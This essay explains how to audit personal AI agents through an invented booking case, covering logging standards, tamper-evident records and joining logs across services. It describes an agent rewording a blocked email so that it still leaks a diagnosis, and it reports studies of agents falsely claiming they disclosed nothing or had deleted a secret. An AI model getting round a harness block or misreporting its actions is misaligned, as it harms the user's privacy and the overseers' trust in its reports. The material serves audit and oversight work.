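# Auditing AI agents that act for people and hold their personal data

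## What an audit of a personal AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act on other systems as well as write text. A personal agent works in one person's accounts, where it reads mail and calendars, logs in to websites, sends messages and makes payments. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Its advertised uses included ordering groceries and booking flights.

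An audit of a personal AI agent uses records to establish afterwards what the agent did, whether it had permission and who is accountable for the result. The user is the person the agent acts for, the operator is the company or person that runs it, and a service is any website, account or system it acts on. Anyone who delegates a task ends up knowing less about it than whoever does the work, which economists call information asymmetry. Kolt argues that this also applies to AI agents, and that without a detailed record of what went wrong, the person who delegated can neither fix the problem nor prevent it from happening again.

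### How an agent acts in someone's accounts

The agent runs in a loop. The operator's program sends the model a text containing the user's request, a description of each available tool and the results so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to a program outside the model, such as a request to send an email with a given recipient, subject and body. The operator's program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again, until the model returns a final answer.

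The model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a mailbox. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the harness as the place where audit evidence is created or lost. The ordered record of one run is called a trace.

The harness also needs access to the user's accounts. If the agent has her password, it can do whatever she can, and the service can't easily tell the two apart. An access token limits the agent to specific actions, such as reading her calendar but not deleting it, for a limited time. The service issues the token after the user logs in there herself and approves a request. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons, works this way. An agent that operates the user's own browser can work without a password or token, because the browser already holds a session,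 a piece of data that marks it as logged in.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, is a common format for services to list their tools and for agents to call them. An agent using MCP to reach a private mailbox still needs a token or another credential. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public documentation, found that 20 of 30 prominent agents supported MCP at the end of 2025. How an agent gets into an account matters to an auditor because it affects what the service logs. If the agent logs in with the user's password or clicks in the user's browser session, the log may well name only the user.

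### Ana's appointment

For concreteness, take an invented case. Ana asks her assistant for a physiotherapy appointment on Thursday for at most 60 euros, and for a note to her manager. Ten actions follow:

1. The assistant reads her calendar.
2. It searches her mail.
3. It opens a referral letter, which states her diagnosis.
4. It queries one clinic about times and prices.
5. It queries another clinic.
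6. It hands the booking to the second clinic's own agent.
7. The clinic's agent reserves a slot.
8. The assistant pays 55 euros.
9. It drafts an email to the manager with the referral letter attached, and a rule in the harness blocks the email.
10. It sends a reworded email, without the attachment, that names the diagnosis.

Ana gets her appointment within budget, and her manager learns what is wrong with her.

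Agents have failed this way in tests. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested fifteen agents on 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each task specified items that the agent's message had to contain and items that it had to leave out, and the agent could see both. No attacker took part. Twelve of the fifteen agents disclosed a forbidden item in more than half of the tasks, and the average was 67.9%. Agents that were good at including the required items could still leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro included them in 96.6% of tasks and disclosed a forbidden item in 98.3%, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 81.2% and 13.7%. These rates do not predict how often Ana would have this problem, because the search that generated the tasks favoured those in which trial agents leaked. Goel and Gurevych interpret the rates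 as a ranking of the agents under stress.

Their standard is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it respects the norms of the context in which someone shared it. Ana's diagnosis is appropriate in a letter to a clinic, but including it in a note to her manager breaks the norm.

*AgentTell* (2026) suggests that Ana can't rely on the assistant to tell her what it disclosed. It studied browser agents whose behaviour gives away private facts, for example when an agent opens a help page that exists only for one subscription plan. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which an agent leaked such facts, it told the user in its closing message, without qualification, that it had disclosed nothing personal. An audit therefore needs other evidence to check the closing message against.

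### What the words mean

Five neighbouring terms run together in this literature. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), for one, puts observability and accountability into a single principle.

Transparency here means what developers and operators publish about a system in general. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, but even if they had found it for every entry, Ana would learn nothing from it about her own email. Observability means that the events inside a run are visible, typically to engineers on a dashboard. A reviewer still has to reconstruct which of those events matter for a particular conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*.

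A system is auditable when it leaves an audit trail, a set of records complete and trustworthy enough to establish what happened and whether the rules allowed it. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that actions and decisions stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Auditing is the examination of those records. Its purpose is accountability, which means that somebody can determine whether the agent kept the rules and who is responsible if it did not. A legal duty to log, such as Article 12 of the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, puts events on record, but those records may not be enough to determine whether a particular email broke the rules.

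*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced much of the terminology for these tools. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and proposes three kinds of measure to obtain it. An agent identifier indicates to other parties whether an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could have shown the clinics at actions 4 and 5 that the request came from a program. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and can stop it, as the rule did at action 9. Activity logs keep inputs and outputs for later investigation.

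Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring does not require storage. A filter can block a message without keeping a record, which suits customers who want no logs. But this complicates an audit, because Ana's operator could have blocked the first email and have no record of it.

### The verdict and its five parts

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict that an auditor should be able to defend. They write it as a tuple:

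$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is the context in which it occurred, and $\nu$ is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, meaning a machine-checkable rule about actions. The entry $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is the guarantee that protects the record against alteration. For Ana's complaint, $s$ is the email at action 10 with its full text, $c$ includes the block just before it, $\nu$ is "violate" under a rule against sending health data to an employer, $r$ runs from the mail tool back through the assistant to Ana, and $\sigma$ might be a signed log. The conditions on the five entries are, in order, action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

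A log might have an entry for all ten actions but store only the tool's name, the time and "success". An auditor could then see that the agent sent the email but couldn't establish what the manager read, because the log doesn't include the email's text. Nian and colleagues describe such an action as covered but not recoverable.

If the text is restored but action 9 is removed, the record seems to show one ordinary email, sent at the first attempt. The same email looks like a way around a rule once the block is back in the record. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded what did. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run.

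A record can look complete and still not show whether an agent complied with a rule. Suppose the entry for the payment at action 8 holds the payee, the amount and the time. Ana's budget rule is easy to check, since 55 is less than 60. But a second rule, "no payment without prior approval", cannot be decided if the log has no field for approvals. The check then returns a third value besides "comply" and "violate", written $\bot$, which means the rule is undecidable from this record. Nian and colleagues prove the general proposition that if a policy requires some field, and the record lacks that field for every step that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The converse does not hold, because a policy can be undecidable even when some of those steps have the field. For example, the approval rule would still be undecidable if the assistant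 had paid in two instalments and the log held an approval for only the first.

If the clinic's agent had reserved the wrong day, establishing responsibility would require connecting two records. The assistant's record ends at the hand-off in action 6, and the clinic's may begin with a request from an unnamed program, so it may be impossible to connect them even if both are accurate. The audit also has to trace the instruction to whoever gave it, who may not be the user. In a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the mailbox's owner asked a mail assistant for messages, and it returned them with private details unredacted.

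Even a complete chain of hand-offs leaves open what each party legally owed to whom. Kolt explains that under the American common law of agency, an agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to its principal for the subagent's conduct, but it is often unclear whether a given actor is a subagent or merely provides a service. The clinic's agent could be described either way.

Evidence integrity concerns whether the record stays intact after it is made. The operator might delete action 9 from its database after Ana complains. Two cryptographic tools make this harder.

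A cryptographic hash function turns any data, a single word or a whole mailbox, into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a string. In a log, the hash of each entry can cover the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. An edit to entry 9 changes $h_9$ and every hash after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. If nobody outside kept one, the operator can recompute the rest of the chain and it will fit again.

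Software computes a digital signature from the data and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check the signature, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly this data, but it does not show that the data is true. An operator that holds the private key can also sign a doctored version.

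Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. They describe signed records as the ones outsiders can verify without relying on the system that produced them. That seems right only if the operator cannot secretly sign a second version.

How far each part can fail without affecting the others depends on the rule being checked. In the first case, the missing email text also prevents an auditor from deciding whether the agent broke a rule against disclosing health data, but a rule that emails to the manager need approval may still be checkable. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that compliance depends on action and context, and that everything depends on integrity. Few of these failures can be repaired afterwards. Later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace, and a signature added later gives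 no assurance that the record wasn't edited before it was signed.

### Whether five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that any sixth condition would either reduce to one of the five, as timeliness reduces to policy checkability, or constrain how an audit is designed, as privacy does. They offer no formal proof and have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system. Their informal argument is also a little circular, because five conditions are naturally enough for a verdict with five parts. Researchers need to test whether such a verdict would give Ana what she needs.

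She would probably want to know why it happened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists which input caused an action among the things an operator must establish, but $V$ has no field for it. Perhaps Ana's request was too vague, or perhaps a message that turned up in the mail search contained a hidden instruction to mention health details. The chain of components from Ana to the mail tool is the same in both cases. A full record includes the inputs to every step, so it contains the cause, but an auditor still has to find it. The same paper reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from systems with several agents, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

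The compliance slot does not cover Ana's complaint. Nian and colleagues restrict it to structural policies, such as "tool X requires prior user approval", and leave out rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. "Tell my manager no more than she needs" also depends on meaning. If the rule that stopped action 9 checked only for attached medical documents, then action 10 complied with it. An auditor could fill all five slots correctly and return "comply" even though the manager had learned the diagnosis.

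The main obstacle here is deciding what counts as a leak, rather than detecting one. In the tests by Goel and Gurevych, string matching and a language-model judge agreed in 97.7% of cases on whether a leak had occurred, but those tests had a list of forbidden items, and nobody wrote one for Ana. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea on 12 routine tasks, warns that automated and human graders may disagree because people differ over what a task and its context call for.

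Access looks like the best candidate for a sixth condition. In the informal definition by Nian and colleagues, an auditable system "produces, preserves, and exposes" evidence, but none of their formal thresholds measures exposure. An operator could meet every threshold by keeping a flawless signed log of Ana's run, even if it refused to show the log to her or anyone she appoints. This is a practical concern, since Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of 30 agents provide detailed action traces, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they hit a rate limit.

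Privacy enters the audit of a personal agent in two ways. It is a rule about what the assistant may disclose, which the audit examines as part of $\nu$, and it is a limit on what the log may hold. Nian and colleagues call this limit a constraint, which is defensible as long as it binds. But it does not bind under their definition, which sets minimum levels for how much the record captures and no maximum, so a fuller record never counts against a system. A log that stores the whole referral letter scores at least as well as one that stores a hash and the label "health", and whoever audits the fuller log reads what the manager should not have read. Nian and colleagues concede the conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They name redaction and controlled access as plausible remedies but do not establish which of them would leave enough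 detail for an audit.

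## Recording what the agent did

An audit trail for an agent usually starts as monitoring data, which engineers collect to find faults and slow steps in software. The basic unit is the span, a record of one timed step with a name, a start, an end and a set of named fields called attributes. Every span carries the identifier of its trace. When one step starts another, the second span also holds the identifier of the first, its parent, and software can use these links to rebuild the run as a tree. Part of Ana's might look like this:

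```
invoke_agent  assistant
├── chat
├── execute_tool  read_calendar
├── chat
├── execute_tool  open_letter
├── ...
├── invoke_agent  clinic_booking
├── execute_tool  pay
└── execute_tool  send_email
```

Here `chat` is a call to the model, `execute_tool` is a tool call and `invoke_agent` is the start of an agent. The names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for monitoring data.

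The tree shows the order of the steps and which step started which. It doesn't show what a step relied on, and Nian and colleagues note that an auditor has to infer this. The diagnosis in Ana's email came from the referral letter, but the tree shows the two tool calls only as siblings.

### What OpenTelemetry requires and leaves out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight attributes for a tool call and gives each a requirement level. If the level is "opt-in", recording software leaves the attribute out unless someone switches it on.

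| Attribute | Requirement level | For Ana's email |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | `execute_tool` |
| Error type | Required if the call failed | Absent |
| Tool name | Recommended | `send_email` |
| Call identifier, tool description, tool type | Recommended if available | An ID, "sends an email", "function" |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Recipient, subject, body |
| Result | Opt-in | Confirmation from the mail server |

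A log that follows these conventions can show that the assistant sent an email without showing the recipient or the content. None of the eight attributes records an approval or the rule that the harness applied.

A blocked call may leave even less of a record. At action 9, the harness blocked the model's attempt to use the mail tool, so the tool never ran and there may be no tool span. The attempted call appears in the model's output, but recording that output is also opt-in, as is recording the messages sent to the model, its standing instructions and the list of tools it could use.

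OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content out by default because of storage cost, regulation and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. An operator can choose to put the content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for cases such as test systems. For live systems with sensitive or bulky data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference on the span. An auditor then needs access to both stores, and the conventions do not yet define a common way to write the reference. Recording software may also let operators truncate or filter messages.

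Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to measure how slow a tool is, but it is useless to Ana if her run isn't in it. The conventions partly address this by letting an operator install a hook, a piece of its own code that receives the content and uploads it elsewhere. Recording software should call the hook whether or not it keeps the span. The hook may also alter the content before anything is stored, so an auditor would have to know what it does.

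OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identifier, name and version, and the conversation's identifier, to the record of an agent's start. A newsletter from the company TinyFish points out that these fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, that they still had the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, recording software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default, so two logs from the same week may use different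 names for the same field. An auditor who searches for only one of those names will miss entries.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a different log format, designed for audits. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, and it has no formal standing. Every record must contain eleven fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. The outcome can be "denied", so action 9 would have its own entry. Records of tool calls must also include the tool's name and a hash of the parameters, but the parameters themselves are not logged.

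The hash would help Ana only if someone else still had the email. If her manager produced a copy, an auditor could hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash, provided the auditor could rebuild the parameters exactly as the tool received them. Without a copy, the hash shows that the assistant sent some particular text, but the auditor can't recover the text from it.

### Where to put the recorder

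An operator can record what an agent does from inside the agent's own program, where the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls are all available. But developers have to add recording to every tool. OpenTelemetry encourages them to do this by hand where automatic recording doesn't cover a tool, and calls to any tool they forget aren't recorded. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on the same machine might also be able to change the log.

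A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools, so that calls have to pass through it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gateway that some of them built. It extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies before anything executes. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It records the tool's name, full arguments and output, the time and the decision, whatever that decision is.

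In their test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the team selected and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Ana would not notice the delay, because a model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds. I trust the timing more than the perfect blocking score, because the team chose the attacks and built the tool. The timing applies only to checks of this kind, and a gateway that used a second language model to judge whether an email revealed too much would be slower.

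A gateway doesn't record anything that bypasses it, or what the model read before making a call. Nian and colleagues add that Aegis records which component made the call, but not the full chain of parties behind it.

The service keeps the third possible record. Ana's mail provider has a copy of the email her manager received, which the assistant's operator can't edit. Only the clinic can record how its agent reserved the slot.

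| Recorder | What it can record of Ana's run | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Actions 1–6 and 8–10, with the model's inputs and outputs | The reservation at the clinic, and any tool without recording |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, and the block if the rule sits there | What the model read, and calls by other routes |
| Mail service | The email that went out, with its text | The blocked draft, and possibly the fact that an agent sent it |

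No single record covers the whole run. The operator's record shows how the email came about, and an auditor can check its accuracy against the provider's copy. To do this, the auditor has to match entries held by different companies.

### Clicks and screenshots

Some agents operate a browser as a person would. The model receives a screenshot and returns an instruction such as "click at 412, 630" or "type 55". The harness carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. Paying the clinic may then take twenty clicks and keystrokes, all recorded under tool names like `click` and `type`, instead of one tool call with a payee and an amount.

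When a log records clicks as screen coordinates, an auditor needs the screenshot from just before each click to see that the button at that position was "Pay now", and the one after it to see whether the payment went through. Some harnesses also read the page's underlying code and can log the button's label and the page's address, which are easier to search than images. The address also matters because browser agents can disclose a private fact merely by opening a particular page.

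A gateway has the same difficulty. A rule against payments without approval is easy to apply to a tool named `pay`, but a gateway that receives a click can identify it as a payment only by examining the page. The clinic's website receives an ordinary request from Ana's logged-in browser. Screenshots fill some of these gaps, but they also capture whatever else was on the screen.

### Measuring a log with gaps

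Suppose Ana's operator records the arguments and results of tool calls but removes the bodies of emails because it considers them too sensitive. Its log also lacks action 7, which took place at the clinic, and action 9, because the mail tool never ran. Nian and colleagues offer measures of how useful such a log is.

Write $\hat F(s)$ for the set of fields that the log preserves about step $s$, and $S_{rel}$ for the steps that matter to policy. Action coverage is the share of those steps that left any trace at all:

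$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

If all ten of Ana's actions count, the log covers eight, and the result is 0.8.

Record fidelity looks only at the covered steps, $S_{cov}$. For each, it takes the fields needed to reconstruct the step's outward effect, $F_{obs}(s)$, and averages the share that survives:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

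Suppose an email needs four fields: recipient, subject, attachments and body. The log has all but the body, and the other seven covered actions are complete, so fidelity is (7 + 0.75) / 8, or about 0.97. That score is misleadingly high for a log that lacks the sentence Ana is complaining about. The formula gives the body no more weight than the subject line, and averaging over eight actions makes the loss look even smaller.

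Lifecycle coverage is the share of phases whose existence and label an auditor can infer from the log. A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps with the same label. Ana's run can be divided into six phases: reading (actions 1–3), enquiry (4–5), delegation (6–7), payment (8), blocked email (9) and email (10). Five of the six are visible, so coverage is 0.83. A companion measure, gap burden, is the total length of the missing phases, here one step. The lost reservation affects neither measure, because action 6 already shows that there was a delegation.

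These results depend heavily on the labels. If the operator labels both actions 9 and 10 "email", they form one phase, and action 10 alone makes it visible. Coverage rises to 5 out of 5 and the gap burden falls to zero, although the log hasn't changed.

The last measure is the share of policies that the log can decide:

$$\mathrm{SPDR} = \frac{|\{\pi \in \Pi : \pi(\mathcal{L}) \neq \bot\}|}{|\Pi|}$$

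where $\Pi$ is the set of policies and $\pi(\mathcal{L})$ is the result of checking policy $\pi$ against the log $\mathcal{L}$. Take five rules for Ana's assistant, and assume that the operator's log has no field for blocks, while a complete record would include blocks and approvals.

| Rule | From the operator's log | From a complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at most 60 euros | Comply | Comply |
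| Book only for Thursday | Undecidable | Comply |
| Send the manager no medical attachment | Comply | Comply |
| After a block, ask Ana before trying again | Undecidable | Violate |
| Send the manager no text naming the diagnosis in the letter | Undecidable | Violate |

The log decides two rules out of five, or 0.4. Both violations are among the rules it can't decide.

An undecidable rule at least shows the auditor that something is missing. Now suppose that every entry has a field for whether the harness allowed the call, but action 9 is still absent. A checker looks for blocks, finds none and returns "comply" for the fourth rule. This verdict is wrong, but the measure still counts it, so the share of decided policies rises to 0.6. Any verdict that something never happened depends on how completely the log covers the agent's actions. The verdict on the attachments rule could be wrong for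 the same reason, since one unlogged email could have broken that rule.

### What one missing field does

The stripped email bodies matter so much because a missing field can make a policy undecidable, as Nian and colleagues prove. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that policy $\pi$ requires. The policy can be decided only if every field in $F_\pi$ appears somewhere in the evidence. If any field is missing, the policy is undecidable, written $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$.

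Without email bodies in the log, an auditor can't check any rule about their content. For example, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant named a diagnosis, gave out Ana's home address or promised a payment on her behalf.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable policy. That definition is a little too strict. Checking the rule "no payment above 60 euros without approval" normally requires both the amount and the approval, so under the proposition the rule is undecidable if the log has no approval field. But Ana's assistant paid 55 euros, so the amount alone shows that the payment complied. The proposition holds in practice if $F_\pi$ contains only the fields needed for the specific case.

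They set no minimum values for the measures and say that these depend on the risks of each deployment. Judging by Ana's log, an operator shouldn't start from a target number, since coverage of 0.8 and fidelity of 0.97 could pass many thresholds. It would be safer to write the rules first and use them to decide which fields the log must keep.

### When the record fails

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's files and mail, had a gap of this kind in its audit log. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio made it public in August 2025. The log normally listed the files Copilot had used for an answer, but when Korman asked for a summary of a file and told Copilot not to link to it, the log omitted the file. The request needed no special access or technical skill, so employees could have caused the same gap by accident. Microsoft fixed the fault, but Korman reported that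 it did not plan to notify customers.

The log recorded the conversation but not the file access. A customer investigating a leak would have found a normal-looking entry, with no sign that a file was missing from it. If Ana's referral letter had been in such a system, the log could have shown a chat about her appointment but no record of access to the letter.

Other products have left whole categories of activity out of their records. When Anthropic brought Cowork, its agent for office tasks, to business customers in early 2026, it warned on its help pages that audit logs, data exports and its Compliance API did not capture Cowork activity. Companies use the Compliance API to collect records for their own reviews. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can export data in OpenTelemetry's format, and according to the monitoring company Honeycomb, it fills in fields such as the conversation,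 the model and the tool name. Agents from the same vendor can therefore produce different records, so a buyer has to check each product and each export separately.

If there is no log, an agent's text may still contain some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, which slightly biases an agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the registry of keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models produce, to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested. This could help show whether the assistant or the clinic's agent wrote a disputed sentence, if both had used the method from the start,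 but it could not recover the blocked email.

### The agent's own account

An agent can misreport what it did as well as what it disclosed. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks working with agents and trying to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported a task as done when the state of the system contradicted the report.

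One agent promised to keep a secret that someone had emailed to it. It had no tool for deleting the message, so it reset its local mail setup and reported the secret as deleted, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. An auditor who had only the agent's report would have accepted it, while checking the mailbox was enough to show that the report was false. The study is a collection of incidents, some of which the researchers provoked, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport what they did.

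A model can misreport what it did without intending to deceive. It writes its closing message from the text in its context, so if a tool returned "success" for the wrong operation, the message will repeat the error. The same caution applies to some fields in audit formats, such as the optional ones in Sharif's draft for the agent's confidence in a decision and its own estimate of an action's risk. These are worth keeping as evidence of what the agent reported at the time, but they can't replace the tool's response or the state of the account.

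### Who has to build the record

International guidance on managing AI agents divides responsibility for logging according to what each party controls. Developers build the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, plans the agent rejected, and how retrieved information influenced a decision. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The company that deploys the agent adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs and sets up alerts.

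For Ana, the developer would have to make sure that a blocked call produces a log entry, and the operator would have to decide whether to keep the bodies of emails. Neither can rely on the default settings, which omit the content. Recording the plans the agent rejected and what influenced it is harder, because a model's written reasoning is another account by the agent and may not reflect what determined the output.

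When several agents work together, the guidance makes the operator of the layer that coordinates them responsible for a coherent audit trail. That works inside one company, but Ana's assistant and the clinic's agent have different operators, and nobody runs a layer that coordinates both.

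## Joining records held by different services

After Ana's assistant hands the booking to the clinic's agent at action 6, three services hold separate parts of the evidence. The assistant's operator has Ana's request and whatever the clinic's agent wrote back. The clinic has the reservation, but may not know that Ana set a limit of 60 euros. The payment company has a record of a 55 euro transfer, but nothing that connects it to an appointment. An auditor who obtains all three logs still has to work out which entries belong together, and if the clinic took thirty bookings that afternoon, the time and price may not be enough to identify Ana's.

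### The trace header

Engineers meet the same problem inside a single company, where one click on a website can set off requests between dozens of programs. A common solution is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It adds a header, a labelled line of text, to each web request:

`traceparent: 00-7c1f0a94e2b84d5fa6630be19d27c845-3ae8d15b60f7924c-01`

The hyphens separate four parts: the format version, an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier for the span that sent the request, and a set of flags, one of which indicates that the sender may have recorded the trace. A second header, `tracestate`, carries extra data for particular monitoring products.

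At action 6, the assistant's software opens a span for the hand-off and puts the trace identifier and the span's identifier in the header. The clinic's software reads the header, opens its own span under the same trace identifier and records the assistant's span as the parent. When the clinic's agent then calls the clinic's calendar, it passes on the trace identifier but replaces the span identifier with its own. Each party keeps its own log, and an auditor who gets all the logs can search for the trace identifier and rebuild the tree.

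This works only if everyone cooperates. The header is unsigned, so any program can send any identifier, and the standard allows a recipient to start a new trace. The identifiers are random numbers, which don't indicate that the request came from an agent, that the agent was working for Ana, or what she had allowed it to do. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes Trace Context as a possible basis for audits, but one that needs extending with identity, delegation and the state of authorisation.

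### The audit context and four kinds of record

Their architecture is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so like Sharif's log format it has no formal standing, and its field names are placeholders. The user's side, the agent and the service each record their own part, with no central observer. Every request carries an audit context so that someone can join the records later. The context holds a trace identifier, the identifier of the preceding event, the acting party, the party it acts for, the delegation chain so far and a reference to the current permissions.

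Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two ways to carry the context, in new HTTP headers or inside the access token. The token is convenient because the service has to check it anyway, but agents often use one token for many requests. If a token lasts an hour and records Ana's first instruction as the preceding event, anything she asks for later in that hour will appear to follow from that instruction, unless the operator obtains a new token. The draft is also inconsistent about the token's subject field, which identifies the user according to the text but the agent in the sample token.

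The records come in four types:

| Record type | What it captures | Example from Ana's run |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals, and conversation between agents | Ana's request for an appointment |
| Action | An operation at the point where it takes effect | The reservation |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The assistant lets the clinic's agent book |
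| Authorisation transition | Permissions before and after a change, and what triggered it | Ana approves a payment |

Authorisation has its own record type because an agent's permissions can change during a run. Ana might approve a payment at 14:02 and withdraw the permission at 14:05. If both changes are recorded in order, an auditor can work out whether the agent still had permission when it paid.

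The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action records. Its overview says the agent writes them, while services produce separate service records. Its later definition places an action record at the boundary where the action took effect, and says tools and services should record the request as they observed it, whatever the agent reported. The later version is much better for an audit, because otherwise the action record of Ana's payment is the assistant's own account. Keeping both accounts would be better still, since an auditor could check them for differences.

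The user's record has a similar weakness. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's side to record what the user asked for, but Ana types her request into an app that probably belongs to the assistant's operator. If so, the same company keeps two of the three supposedly separate records. Kühlewind and Birkholz also expect an identifiable record when an agent should have asked a human for approval and didn't. It isn't clear who would write it, since an agent that failed to ask is unlikely to record the failure.

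The records can go to an external audit store that is logically separate from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of its own actions may be useful to engineers but can't settle a dispute with a third party. Their alternative to an external store is in-band storage, where each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over the connection they already have. Ana's assistant would then receive the clinic's record of the reservation along with the confirmation. No separate service is needed, and if both sides keep copies and one later changes its copy, the two will no longer match. But the same company runs the agent and its store, so an auditor has to trust that company more. The arrangement is also designed for two agents, so it would not by itself bring in records from an ordinary payment company.

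### Rebuilding the booking

Suppose that everyone in Ana's case supports the audit context. A search for the trace identifier might return these records for actions 6 to 8, together with the request that led to them:

| Record | Held by | Preceding event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1` | Assistant's operator | None | Ana asks for Thursday, at most 60 euros |
| `del-6` | Assistant's operator | `int-1` | Clinic's agent may book one appointment |
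| `act-7` | Clinic | `del-6` | Thursday, 15:00, reserved at 55 euros |
| `act-8` | Payment company | `int-1` | 55 euros paid to the clinic for Ana |

The auditor follows the links in the third column, which are more reliable than timestamps because three companies' clocks may not agree. The reservation links back to Ana's request through the delegation, and the payment links to it directly. The auditor can then compare each action with the authority it was taken under. Only the one permitted appointment was booked, on the right day and within the budget.

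Now suppose the clinic's agent had reserved Friday. Kühlewind and Birkholz motivate their work with a similar case, in which a user asks for a cheap flight, gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after three agents have handled the request, and wants to know whose agent was at fault. Their sample delegation record wouldn't show this, because it contains only a scope, such as permission to send email, and an expiry time. A scope of "book one appointment" covers both Thursday and Friday. The auditor would need either a delegation record that lists the day as an explicit constraint or the messages between the two agents, which would count as an interaction record. If the assistant asked for Thursday, the clinic's agent made the mistake.

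The table also has no link between the reservation and the payment. The assistant paid because Ana had asked for an appointment and because the clinic had reserved one, but each sample record in the draft has room for only one preceding event. An auditor must therefore infer from the payee and the amount that `act-8` paid for `act-7`. That is easy here but would be harder if Ana had booked two sessions at the same price. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, makes the general point that when an outcome has several causes, the auditor has to recover a network of interactions rather than a single chain.

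If the clinic keeps no records, `act-7` is missing. The assistant's log may still hold the clinic's reply, "Thursday, 15:00, confirmed", which is evidence of what the clinic's agent wrote but not of what it entered in the calendar. If Ana arrived on Thursday and found no appointment, nobody could show whether the agent never made the reservation or someone at the clinic deleted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion between operators in all the roles.

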